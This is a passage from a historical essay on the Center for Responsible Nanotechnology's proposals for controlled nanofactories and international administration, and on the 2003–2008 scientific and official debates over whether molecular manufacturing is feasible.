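This form of the principle does not settle which course is least risky or what is feasible, so Treder had to argue both points. He thought nobody could enforce a permanent worldwide ban. He wrote that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had been more or less successful, yet many countries had still acquired them in half a century. The technologies that would lead to a nanofactory also had legitimate uses in medicine and electronics. He concluded that the safest option was a single development programme, followed by widespread but restricted use of the result. He promised that CRN would publicly retract this proposal if anyone found a fundamental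 flaw in it.

Like a ban, CRN's plan would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to stop every nanofactory programme in the world except the approved one. CRN answered that few people would bother to start a second programme if they could already use the factories from the first. That is plausible for companies and hobbyists, but much less so for an army that wants weapons the approved factories would not make.

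CRN also opposed a monopoly by any one country, bloc or corporation. In *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, Treder (2006) included avoiding such a monopoly in his definition of responsible development. The single programme would therefore have to be international, shared by the main military powers while each still had reason to fear that another was working alone.

### Accidents and deliberate abuse

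CRN's plan to put nanofactories in ordinary homes made sense only if a factory could not turn into grey goo. Phoenix and Drexler addressed this question in "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004), and Drexler explained their argument to a general audience in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). Factories can make other factories without free-living self-copying machines, and this is simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a practical reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires.

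A fabricator that came loose from a nanofactory would stop working, because it depends on the factory for power, instructions and purified raw material. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes CRN's explanation that grey goo would need five capabilities in one small package. In 2014 Phoenix listed what the builders of grey goo would have to develop: a miniature mobile factory, a way to gather raw material, a way to process it, a small computer for each machine, and a size too small for anyone to clean up easily. A tabletop nanofactory cannot move or feed itself. Drexler wished he had described such a factory sooner, because readers of his early work had imagined swarms of tiny robots. He would have described a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer.

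Somebody might still build a replicator on purpose, and Drexler acknowledged that no physical law forbids one. *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (Phoenix, 2002) noted that some people write computer viruses for fun. In 2014 Phoenix still thought that someone would eventually try to make grey goo, but he and Treder considered it "a feeble weapon" compared with others that people could design. Drexler agreed that the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology amid economic and strategic competition.

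Newspapers found the distinction hard to report. Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* quoted him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, and then, two sentences later, as warning of a far more serious danger from weapons.

### The restricted nanofactory

If deliberate abuse was the main danger, CRN needed a way to stop people from making weapons without stopping them from making everything else. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, compared three policies: banning the technology, confining it to the military, and regulating it modestly while civilian research continued. He warned that too much regulation would drive the work into hiding, where it could end up with too little. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, agreed, citing an earlier version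 of his study. But they thought he had arranged the choices on a single scale from prohibition to freedom, and they proposed regulating the factory and its products separately.

Phoenix and Treder reasoned that most things a nanofactory makes could not make anything else. A car built by one would be about as dangerous as a car built of steel, and governments already know how to regulate cars. The factory is different because it could build weapons or an unrestricted copy of itself. They therefore wanted every nanofactory to build only designs that a central authority had approved. The restricted factory would itself be an approved design, so it could copy itself freely, and every copy would have the same restrictions.

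The simplest way to do this would be to install a fixed set of safe designs and leave out any means of adding more. Phoenix and Treder thought this fairly reliable but not very useful, and they worried that somebody might take the machine apart and reprogramme it. The system they preferred would work like this:

1. A designer submits a product to the authority, which checks it, mostly by computer in simple cases, and adds it to a central library with a cryptographic signature.
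2. A user asks a factory to make the product. The factory contacts the central controller for permission.
3. The factory checks the signature and any conditions attached to the design. A medical tool might need a doctor's request, a commercial product might need payment, and only the inventor could make an unfinished design.
4. If everything is in order, the factory builds the product, and it reports its own status back to the controller.

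A cryptographic signature is a number that the authority calculates from the design file and a secret key. The factory holds a matching public key, which lets it check signatures but not create them. If someone changes one instruction in the file, the signature no longer matches. Phoenix and Treder pointed out that smart cards and mobile phones already used similar methods.

The link to the controller could be permanent. A factory that lost its connection would disable itself for good, and one that detected tampering could raise the alarm in time for the police to arrest someone immediately. If anyone discovered a security flaw in a model, the controller could switch off every factory of that model. A physical connection would also reveal where each factory was, so a country could forbid products its neighbours allowed.

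Phoenix and Treder wanted restrictions to interfere with inventors as little as possible. Designers would work with ready-made blocks of a billion atoms, 1,000 along each side. In diamond, such a block would be just under 200 nanometres across, about the size of the nanoblocks in Phoenix's factory design and several times smaller than a bacterium. A block might contain a tiny motor or computer, and a designer could combine blocks into almost anything. But the blocks would be too large to handle single molecules or take part in the chemistry of living things. As long as none of them contained machinery for mechanosynthesis, nobody could use them to design a new kind of nanofactory.

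With the simplest design kits, even children could safely invent robots. More powerful products would require an engineering certificate. Software would check each design's energy, computing power and mechanical soundness, and officials would examine the few designs that needed new abilities at the molecular scale.

The blocks cleverly address the danger of unlicensed factories, but they do much less to prevent weapons. A small flying machine with a motor and a camera could be a toy, a farm tool or part of a weapon, and software that measures its energy and strength cannot determine its intended use. Phoenix and Treder accepted that product approval would depend partly on human institutions. They thought this would be easier to manage than controlling the factories themselves, because each decision would concern one product and a mistake would do limited harm.

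They also wanted the factories to be widely available. If only a few people had them, the unmet demand would "virtually guarantee an uncontrollable black market". A second project to develop a nanofactory would be far easier than the first, and far more dangerous, because the resulting factory would be unrestricted. The more people could get from an approved factory, the less reason they would have to start such a project or buy from one.

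This argument is hard to reconcile with their aim of protecting intellectual property and existing commercial interests. Raw materials might cost only a few dollars, but a poor family that could not afford a product's licence fee would still have a motive to look for an unlocked factory. Phoenix and Treder told Cascio in 2006 that artificial scarcity, whether from military secrecy, needless safety rules or intellectual property law, could let millions of people die unnecessarily.

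### What would happen if someone broke the lock

Phoenix and Treder wrote that the controls on a nanofactory could be "virtually unbreakable". They needed to be, because anyone who made an unlocked factory could use it to make more and give them away.

Wide distribution makes a broken lock harder to prevent. If there are N factories, and each has a small chance p of having its lock broken in a year, the chance of at least one break is about 1 − e^(−Np). With a billion factories and a one-in-a-billion chance for each, that is 63 per cent a year. For the yearly chance to be 1 per cent, each factory's chance would have to be about one in 100 billion. Large numbers were an advantage in Phoenix's factory design, because a spare machine could take over from a broken one, but they are a disadvantage here because one broken lock is enough for the controls to fail.

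The formula treats the attempts as independent, which is too simple. Attackers learn from one another, and a flaw in one factory would exist in every other factory of the same model. On the other hand, the controller might learn of an attack and switch off every factory of that model, though the shutdown would not affect an unlocked copy built without a link.

Cascio raised the same difficulty in 2006 with the example of copied films and software. Technical restrictions keep ordinary people from making even harmless copies, but do little to stop professional pirates who sell thousands on the street. Phoenix and Treder had cited the coming use of cryptography to protect digital media as evidence that their controls would work. But programmers had broken the copy protection on DVDs in 1999 and published the method.

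The locks on nuclear weapons offer a more encouraging comparison. According to the chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, all operational US warheads have electronic locks that terrorists without expert help would find difficult, though not necessarily impossible, to bypass. But those warheads number in the thousands and stay under guard, while CRN wanted to put nanofactories in people's kitchens. A thief who bypassed a warhead's lock would also have only one weapon, whereas a thief who bypassed a nanofactory's lock could make as many as power and raw material allowed.

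The central controller would be another weak point. Somebody who stole its secret key could sign any design, and every factory would accept it. The permanent connection is also a risk. A storm, a power cut or an attack on the network could put a whole region's factories out of use for good if each one destroys its own ability to work whenever it loses contact. Phoenix and Treder expected nanofactories to bring quick, cheap aid in emergencies, but connections are most likely to fail in disaster areas. Engineers could allow a factory a few days offline, but that would also give a thief a few days to open it.

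Another problem with this scheme is that the lock would restrain households, companies and criminals, while the arms race it was supposed to help prevent, and the war CRN feared, would be between governments. Some organization would need unrestricted factories to develop new designs and replace old models. If CRN was right that a sole owner of molecular manufacturing would be a superpower, that organization would be one. Its member governments might settle their differences within it, but if they could not, the lock on everyone else's factory would not restrain them.

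### Who would run the controller

Phoenix had been thinking about such an organization since before CRN existed. In *Administering Nanotechnology*, a post on a Foresight Institute website, he described a plan he had worked out with Robert Chappell for one international body with three branches. He developed the reasoning behind the plan in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* in December 2002, and CRN presented it at a conference in Darmstadt, Germany, in October 2003, in a paper published as "Three Systems of Action".

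The idea came from the writer Jane Jacobs, who had distinguished the ethics of people who guard things from those of people who trade them. Phoenix added a third system, which he credited to Pat Gratton, for things that anyone can copy at almost no cost. He argued that each system suits a particular kind of work.

| | Guardian | Commercial | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at | Preventing loss | Trade that benefits both sides | Sharing what anyone can copy |
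| Example | A frontier fortress | A neighbourhood shop | An open-source software project |
| Use of force | Relies on it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Trade | Avoids it | Relies on it | Avoids it |
| Openness | Will deceive for the sake of the task | Honest | Publishes everything |
| Planning horizon | Decades | Years | Months |

Phoenix thought that no organization could follow more than one of these systems without becoming confused or corrupt. Soldiers who trade may sell their loyalty, and a shop that uses force on its customers is no longer trading. A nanofactory would need all three kinds of organization. If somebody designs a good water filter, a company will want to sell the design, a volunteer will want to give it away, and an official will want to know whether the same parts could make something dangerous. Each concern is legitimate, and an organization that employed only one kind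 of person would neglect the others.

In the three-branch plan, each branch would work out its own answer to a question before negotiating with the others. The body would certify products, settle disputes over intellectual property, and decide matters such as whether people could make mind-altering drugs at home. It would also search for unauthorized assembler projects and inspect military programmes. Phoenix wanted all the major industrial countries to have representatives in the Guardian branch. The Commercial branch might resemble a large business consortium.

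He left open the hardest part, which was how to resolve disagreements between the branches. If the Information branch wanted to publish a design that the Guardian branch considered a weapon, he called for compromise but did not specify who would have the final word. Members of the Guardian branch would also have trouble agreeing with one another, because they would be the governments whose rivalry made the body necessary, and they would be inspecting one another's armies.

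Phoenix wrote in 2002 that a nanotechnology police force would need "broad powers to exert force on random people or property", and that it had to be incorruptible. He thought the Guardian rules against trading and in favour of exclusivity would help keep it honest. Those rules might prevent bribery, but they would do little to restrain an honest officer who obeyed a bad order. An earlier Foresight text, *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, had noted that watchers "often aren't very well watched", and that somebody would eventually escape any system of arms control. CRN listed pervasive surveillance among the dangers of molecular manufacturing, yet the controls it proposed included factories that would report their location and might put tracking devices in their products.

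In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), Treder said that no existing body could administer the technology globally and that work should start immediately because creating one might take as long as twenty years. But CRN also thought that nanofactories might arrive within a decade. If both estimates were right, the world would have had to manage without the new body for about ten years, and CRN had no equally detailed plan for that period.

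### The case for openness

Cascio told Phoenix and Treder that control from above would be marginally effective at best, and that it would drive the worst uses underground and prevent ordinary people from doing useful, low-risk things. He preferred to make designs public, so that professionals and interested amateurs everywhere could look for dangers and work on remedies. He said that most experts considered open-source software more secure than closed software, and that the treatment for SARS, a respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003, came from open access to the virus's genome.

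These examples are weaker support for openness about weapons. A programmer who finds a flaw in software can send the correction to every user, but a defence against a physical weapon has to be in place before the attack. Nanofactories would shorten the time needed to build that defence, but not to zero. Publishing the SARS genome also did not help the virus, whereas a hostile government could learn a good deal from a published weapon design.

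Despite these objections, Phoenix and Treder partly agreed with Cascio. They thought complete openness would be riskier than complete control in one respect, because hobbyists and criminals could do more harm. But complete control would not be safe either, because the people in power might be "insanely stupid". They thought an open system would probably be little more dangerous than one in which governments outlawed independent nanofactories but could not get rid of them, and that it would leave people better able to defend themselves. They also thought that banning private ownership altogether would be oppressive and probably impossible.

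They also said that if only a thousand people or groups had the technology, there would already be a substantial danger of disastrous abuse, and that a million or even a billion owners might not make it very much worse. This makes sense if one malicious owner can do most of the possible damage. If each owner has a one in a thousand chance of being malicious, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one malicious owner among a thousand, and it is practically certain among a million. Beyond that point, more owners add attackers, but they also add many more people with a reason to build defences.

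If that is right, it weakens the case for the restricted nanofactory. Three years earlier, Phoenix and Treder had called an unregulated one "horrifyingly dangerous in the wrong hands", and the central controller was meant to keep that power from spreading. In 2006 they no longer sounded sure that a single authority was the safest choice, but they told Cascio that a nanofactory could do so many kinds of harm that they were not ready to reject all rules. They said the world would need a mixture of control from above and solutions that emerged from below.

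In 2008 Treder and Phoenix listed the abuse of such authority as a danger in its own right. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, the summary of a conference talk, they named worldwide oppressive governance alongside a fast arms race and economic disruption, and wrote only that "some form of international regulation may be required". Their chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008), also had a section on destructive global governance.

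Phoenix later changed his mind about who should develop the technology. He told GiveWell's interviewer in 2014 that it would be safer for hobbyists and academics to develop molecular manufacturing gradually and in public than for a government to do it in a large and possibly secret project. He thought this would give society time to adjust and make any one country less likely to gain the kind of lead that might provoke a war. He suggested that a funder should first bring together experts to check his analysis and decide whether the technology was too dangerous to develop even in that way.

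## How scientists and officials answered, 2003–2007

CRN's controls would matter only if somebody could build a nanofactory. Richard Smalley, the Nobel laureate who had testified for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, was the most prominent scientist to call Drexler's assemblers impossible. The British physicist Richard Jones, a more careful critic, accepted that they might be possible but considered them unpromising. Official reviewers in Britain and the United States also examined the question, and CRN's founders tried to make their views heard.

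### Smalley and Drexler

Smalley published his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He assumed that an assembler would have to control every atom near where a bond forms, which would take many tiny fingers. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place.

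Drexler answered Smalley with an open letter. It appeared with the three letters that followed in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley described, and that his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds alone would hold their atoms in place. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

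Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, and asked where the assembler would get one. He argued that enzymes work in water, so an assembler that relied on them could not make anything unstable in water. That would rule out silicon, steel, copper and most other materials of modern industry. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, he would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded everyone for centuries.

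Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes or cells. Mechanosynthesis would control where each molecule reacts by positioning it, whereas a chemist working with a flask relies on some sites being more reactive than others. Chemical groups fixed near the site could perform some of the functions of a solvent or an enzyme. Drexler calculated that carefully chosen reactions could run about a million times a second and be as reliable as switching in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or make something else.

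Smalley was not persuaded, and wrote that pushing two molecules together is no more likely to produce the right reaction than pushing a boy and a girl together is to make them fall in love. He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path through a "many-dimensional hyperspace" of possible arrangements, and that a robot arm that moves in only a few directions cannot steer them along it. He thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

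Jones did not believe in Drexler's nanofactories either, but he thought this last argument was wrong. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (MNT, or molecular nanotechnology, was his name for Drexler's proposal), a post on his blog Soft Machines, he pointed out that if the argument were right, ordinary chemistry would be impossible too. Chemists picture a reaction as a landscape in which each point is an arrangement of all the atoms and height is energy. The starting materials lie in one deep valley and the products in another, with a pass between them. Nothing steers the atoms in a flask, but they usually cross by the pass because every other route is much higher. Holding one molecule in place on a surface removes some routes, so it should make the problem easier.

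Jones also cited an experiment in which Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to take two molecules of iodobenzene through a complete reaction. They removed the iodine, pushed the remaining pieces together and joined them into biphenyl. They worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero, and the tip had to add or remove electrons as well as push. The experiment refutes the claim that nobody can steer a reaction with a tip, but it is only weak support for a factory running at room temperature.

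The argument about water was also weak. Phoenix commented on Jones's post that researchers had spent two decades studying enzymes that work without water, and that some worked better that way. But those enzymes are flexible proteins that living cells made in water, so they do not prove that a stiff tool in a vacuum could do the same job.

Smalley's short list was a better objection. Drexler had answered by analogy, arguing that ordinary chemistry already produces metals, semiconductors and diamond, and that positional control would extend what chemists could do with them. He gave no list of reactions that work. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who used scanning probe microscopes, said in an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis. But he could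 not see why Drexler's supporters thought schemes worked out for one material would extend to practically every element. Late in 2004 he wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a single reaction step of the kind described in *Nanosystems*.

### Heat, stickiness and soft machines

Jones, a professor at the University of Sheffield, agreed with Drexler's goal but thought his design was wrong. Drexler had concluded from the example of living cells that engineers with better materials should be able to outdo them. Jones argued in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) that cells work well because evolution has adapted them to conditions at the nanoscale, which are very different from those in a machine shop.

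His example was the tiny submarine that illustrators often draw travelling through the blood. Engineers compare the effects of momentum and viscosity using the Reynolds number, which is density × speed × length ÷ viscosity. For a 100-metre submarine moving at 10 metres a second, it is about a billion. For a submarine one micrometre long, moving ten times its own length each second, it is about 0.00001, so the submarine would stop almost the instant its engine did. Water molecules would also knock it about constantly, and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched. Cells exploit these conditions. Random motion delivers their molecules, surface forces hold the parts together, and their motors work by changing shape.

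Jones therefore favoured soft machines, built from the cell's own components or from synthetic materials that work in similar ways. He thought Drexler's stiff machines would break no physical law, but considered them the approach "least likely to deliver results". They would work against the physics of the nanoscale, and no industry had much experience with them or a strong commercial reason to develop them.

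Unlike the submarine, a nanofactory would be dry and sealed, with no fluid to drag on its parts or bombard them. But heat would still shake the parts, and their surfaces would still attract one another. Jones discussed these problems in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* on Soft Machines, and listed the research he thought could settle them.

| Problem | Why it worried Jones | What he wanted |
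|---|---|---|
| Unstable surfaces | Small, strained parts may rearrange themselves. Some tiny diamonds grow a graphite-like coat. | Quantum calculations for actual machine parts |
| Thermal motion | The supports of a machine wobble as well as its moving parts. | Simulations of complete mechanisms at working temperature |
| Friction | Published simulations gave much higher friction than *Nanosystems* had estimated. | Use of the newer research on friction, and simulations of driven machines |
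| The motor | Drexler had only outlined his electric motor, which needs very exact gaps. | A tested design specifying every atom |
| Getting materials in | The factory must admit raw material but keep out water and oxygen. | A design for a stiff, perfectly selective valve or pump |
| The route | Nobody had shown how to get from wet, soft machines to dry, hard ones. | A concrete proposal, and work with microscope specialists |

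Jones accepted Drexler's method of calculating how far heat displaces a stiff part, but pointed out that Drexler had applied it only to the tip of one positioning arm. The tip must be steady for the machine to work, but that may not be enough if everything holding the arm is shaking too.

Friction would make the stability problem worse by heating the parts. Atoms vibrate about 10¹³ times a second, and the chance that any one vibration gets over an energy barrier E is about e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a part had to cross a barrier of 1 electronvolt, roughly a quarter of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond, to collapse into another shape, it would last a couple of hours on average at room temperature but less than a second at 127 °C. With a barrier of 2 electronvolts, it would last almost indefinitely at room temperature. Stiff machines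 could therefore be stable, but somebody would have to calculate the barriers for each part.

Drexler's allies thought these problems could be solved. The Foresight Institute replied to a later article by Jones with *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, which called several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". The institute said that most tiny diamonds keep their structure if their surfaces are properly treated, and that sealed housings would protect the gears. But a sealed factory still has to take in raw material, so housings do not solve the problem of the valve. The Nanofactory Collaboration, Freitas and Merkle's research group, had been compiling a list of technical challenges since 2001 and included Jones's and Moriarty's concerns in it.

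Phoenix gave a different answer in a comment on the Soft Machines post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He wrote that molecular manufacturing was about combining engineering design with reliable chemical bonds, and that the choice of chemistry did not matter much for many applications. Moriarty disagreed strongly. He thought Drexler had chosen diamond well, since a hydrogen-covered diamond surface is one of the few that stay orderly while being worked on site by site. He expected any other material to raise difficulties like those he had found in Freitas's proposal for diamond. Moriarty's objection is a serious problem for CRN, which had widened its definition in 2004 partly to avoid depending on diamond.

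In the same post Jones found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems*, though he noted that many vital components were still "black boxes". CRN had stated that a fabricator was plausible within a decade. Jones considered this highly implausible, even if scientists already understood everything they needed to. In the discussion of his six challenges, he said that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it, offer $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years. He was disappointed that CRN had not commented on the challenges.

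### The British review

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the benefits and risks of nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), dealt mostly with materials and devices that already existed or soon might. The reviewers were dismissive of Drexler's machines, saying they had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed literature and no interest from industry or mainstream science in developing them.

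The review gave the question little attention. Open Philanthropy later found only two pages in it that discussed related ideas. Those pages drew on the exchange between Smalley and Drexler, the paper by Phoenix and Drexler on safe manufacturing, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Open Philanthropy also thought the reviewers might have been criticizing Drexler's early assemblers and not the nanofactory that had replaced them.

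Drexler was angrier in *Engines of Distortion* (2005), where he protested that the reviewers had twice misstated his views while citing publications in which he said the opposite. He accused Lord Broers, then president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, of joining people who attacked "distorted versions of obsolete scenarios" and ignored all the research since 1990.

### A hearing in Washington

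American supporters had hoped for something more thorough. An early version of the 2003 nanotechnology research bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible, with a timeframe and a research agenda. In the final law, Congress asked only about "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules come together by themselves. Keiper (2005) wrote in *Molecular manufacturing back on the table* that legislators made the change on the advice of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group. Keiper called the new question meaningless because chemists were already doing self-assembly. Phoenix complained in a piece carried by Nanotechnology Now that the new phrase was similar enough to the old one to fool people. He thought the original study could have shown what the technology might do and when.

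The National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, appointed a committee to do the review. It held a public workshop in February 2005, which Keiper attended. Two government officials advised the members to concentrate on a few subjects relevant to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but the members wanted to look at molecular manufacturing. Alan Goldstein of Alfred University said that if they did not, "we can all go home!"

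The committee gave CRN its best official hearing. At its request, Phoenix presented an early version of his paper on developing the technology, and he sat on a panel about terminology. He argued that molecular manufacturing, like quantum computing, was an interesting theory and deserved similar respect. One reader of Keiper's article objected that governments were paying for large experimental programmes in quantum computing, whereas no laboratory was attempting the basic steps described in *Nanosystems*. Phoenix replied that he had meant only that neither field had got beyond toy demonstrations.

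On the second day, Keiper reported, Drexler asked the committee to endorse molecular machines that build with atomic precision as a natural goal for research. Thomas Hartwick, a consultant on the committee, liked big dreams but said it drove him crazy when people made calculations without considering the problems of manufacturing. Kathleen Rest of the Union of Concerned Scientists observed that nobody had yet discussed whether molecular manufacturing was desirable, which was the question CRN most wanted officials to ask. The Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing* quoted a post on CRN's blog in which Phoenix wrote that the meeting had gone "extremely well" and that he was reasonably confident of a fair hearing.

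### What the committee found

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) first answered Congress's question about self-assembly. It found that self-assembly already worked for materials such as membranes and for simple devices such as medical sensors, but was much less promising for complicated products because it could not correct mistakes. If each part has a probability p of going in wrongly, a product with N parts comes out perfect with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, about 90 per cent of 100-part products would be perfect, 37 per cent of 1,000-part products, and only about one in 22,000 of those with 10,000 parts.

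The committee then went beyond its instructions and considered machines that could build complex things with molecular precision. It described how researchers had removed selected hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and used the gaps to put single phosphorus atoms into the crystal. It concluded that no fundamental physical barrier prevents patterning at the atomic scale. If chipmakers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would reach that scale in about 40 years, but the committee stressed that nobody could predict whether they would.

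The committee found no specific error in Drexler's proposals. His arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but the members had trouble judging them because many of the main ideas had not been demonstrated by experiment. Computer models can show that a structure would be stable, but not how to make it. Making large objects by Drexler's methods would require very few errors, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee reported that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it was too early to predict what such systems could eventually do.

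The committee formally concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It said that researchers could calculate how perfect and complex the products might be, but could not predict this with confidence or reliably identify the best research path towards systems that greatly outperform living ones.

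The committee advised funding investigators who could "produce experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". It suggested looking for useful directions that biochemists were not pursuing, choosing a few basic experiments critical to the long-term goal, and designing proof-of-principle studies whose success would be valuable in itself. Foresight welcomed this advice in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. CRN had also asked for research on friction, molecular motors and reliability, but it wanted estimates of performance, time and cost as soon as possible. The committee thought such estimates would not be reliable without more experiments.

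The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. The comparison is flattering because Tsiolkovsky was right, but the first liquid-fuelled rocket did not fly until 1926, and nobody put a satellite into orbit until 1957. Calculations about a machine can be sound half a century before anyone builds it, while CRN was asking governments to act within ten years.

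### The dispute over attention

Smalley thought talk of runaway machines threatened public support for useful research. He told Drexler that he had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, that nearly half of the children believed in self-copying nanobots, and that most were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children", he wrote. The essays came from a competition for self-described "nanogeeks", so they are weak evidence about children in general and even weaker evidence about research budgets.

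Another complaint was that such warnings drew attention away from materials already on sale. Jones wrote in *Physics World* that harmless substances can become dangerous in another physical form, as some minerals do when they form asbestos fibres, and that nobody yet knew whether carbon nanotubes posed a similar danger. He also expected ordinary nanotechnology to make computing and surveillance extremely cheap, and he wanted people to start preparing for that.

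CRN answered that society should deal with both. In July 2003 it issued *CRN Offers Qualified Endorsement of Greenpeace Nanotech Report*. Doug Parr, chief scientist of the environmental group Greenpeace, had proposed treating new nanomaterials as hazardous until someone showed otherwise, and letting a citizens' jury help set research priorities. CRN replied that people use hazardous materials safely all the time, so regulators should decide case by case. It liked the idea of a jury and suggested that the jury consider commissioning a feasibility study of molecular manufacturing. Parr saw no need for grand new ways of involving the public, but CRN expected molecular manufacturing to be disruptive enough to require them.

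CRN's endorsement of Greenpeace does not show that Greenpeace had adopted CRN's concerns. In a follow-up, described in The Kurzweil Library's *CRN Comments on Greenpeace Nanotech Report*, Phoenix claimed that the barriers to an early, limited form of the technology were "mainly those of policy, not technology". None of the National Research Council committee's findings three years later supports that claim.

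CRN also gave a presentation at the US Environmental Protection Agency. CRN had less success with the National Science Foundation. In the Foresight Institute's *NSF misses the point on nanotechnology*, CRN complained that a foundation report had ignored the most important long-term consequences, and Phoenix said people needed to prepare for more than "incremental improvements like new nanoparticles".

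The most direct exchange was in the magazine *The Scientist*, where Chris MacDonald had published an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology. Phoenix replied in *Time and Nanotech* that almost everything in the essay was right. He said people could handle near-term products with the ethical tools they used for other technologies, and should not confuse those products with molecular manufacturing. But he did not think this justified ignoring the longer term. He argued that a programmable system not much better than a ribosome could transform several industries, and that society should plan well in advance because nobody could rule out a system that made large products or copies of itself.

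Phoenix's reply is reasonable but incomplete. Two unpaid volunteers were not taking toxicologists away from their work, and the British reviewers had devoted nearly all their attention to nearer-term concerns. CRN may have had more effect on what the public worried about, which is harder to measure. In 2008 Treder was pleased that the public had come to see toxic nanoparticles as an important but "less critical" worry. He offered no evidence of this change, and workers were already handling nanoparticles, while nanofactories did not exist.

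### Whether CRN won the argument on feasibility

In the same assessment, Treder wrote that CRN and its allies "apparently have won the argument" on feasibility, meaning that claims of impossibility had become less prominent. This had some basis, since Jones and Moriarty had both rejected Smalley's main objections and found no obvious conflict with physical law. But Smalley had died in October 2005, so his silence after that did not mean he had conceded.

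CRN's warnings about an arms race depended on factories that could copy themselves in hours and make almost any weapon. The lack of proof that molecular manufacturing was impossible did not show that such factories could be built. That depended on speed, error rates and the range of possible reactions, which the committee had said nobody could reliably predict.

In a May 2004 statement, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) wrote that scientists who could find no errors in the proposal did not have to accept it, but should say "I don't know" and wait to see whether the engineering worked. It added that anyone who called the idea impossible should have to give specifics. By the end of 2006 Jones and Moriarty had raised many specific objections, and the committee had said in effect that it did not know. Treder still wrote in 2008 that it seemed obvious to "many scientists and other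 observers" that the question was nearly settled, and that mainstream forecasts were moving towards CRN's dates.

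## The dates CRN gave, how it revised them and how it closed, 2002–2008

In July 2002 Phoenix thought it almost certain that somebody would build an assembler by 2032. In January 2005 Treder gave an earlier date, 2020, as almost certain. In 2008 Treder wrote that mainstream forecasts were moving towards CRN's dates, just after he had postponed those dates by about five years.

### Phoenix's three cases

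The first forecast is older than CRN. Five months before the founding, Phoenix (2002), in *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*, argued that nobody could give a sensible timeline for an assembler. Too many things could delay one, and many of them had nothing to do with technology. He thought the date depended much more on politics, and he worked through three cases:

- **A government wants assemblers as soon as possible.** It spends a few billion dollars and puts perhaps 10,000 researchers on many solutions at once. Phoenix thought this might take as little as five to eight years.
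- **No government acts, and a company does it.** The company waits until $100 million would give it a good chance of success in under three years. Phoenix guessed that the tools would need ten years to mature, and that five more would pass before anyone made a convincing business case. He admitted that he was pulling the ten-year figure out of the air.
- **Nobody makes a special effort.** Chemistry, biotechnology and chipmaking improve until a small team can build an assembler with ordinary tools. Phoenix expected assemblers to be commonplace within thirty years, or forty at the most.

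He summed this up as possibly less than ten years, likely fifteen and almost certainly thirty. The fifteen-year figure is a little optimistic even on his own assumptions, because the company in the second case would only start work in the fifteenth year.

The government case is a conditional forecast, one that holds only if something else happens. To get an ordinary forecast from it, one has to allow for the chance that the condition fails. Suppose that a crash programme would have an 80 per cent chance of producing an assembler within ten years, that without one the chance would be 5 per cent, and that the chance of any government starting one was 10 per cent. The overall chance of an assembler within ten years would then be

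0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

or one in eight. These numbers are invented, but any forecaster who wants to say "likely" needs some figure for the programme as well as for the engineering. Phoenix gave none. He suspected that another year or two would pass before the United States was even tempted to begin.

After a team made polio virus from scratch in 2002, Phoenix also expected the first bacterium built from scratch within four years, by 2006. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic genome into an existing bacterial cell. This took twice as long as he expected and fell short of building a whole bacterium, even though the field had a good deal of money and many capable laboratories.

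### From 2032 to 2020

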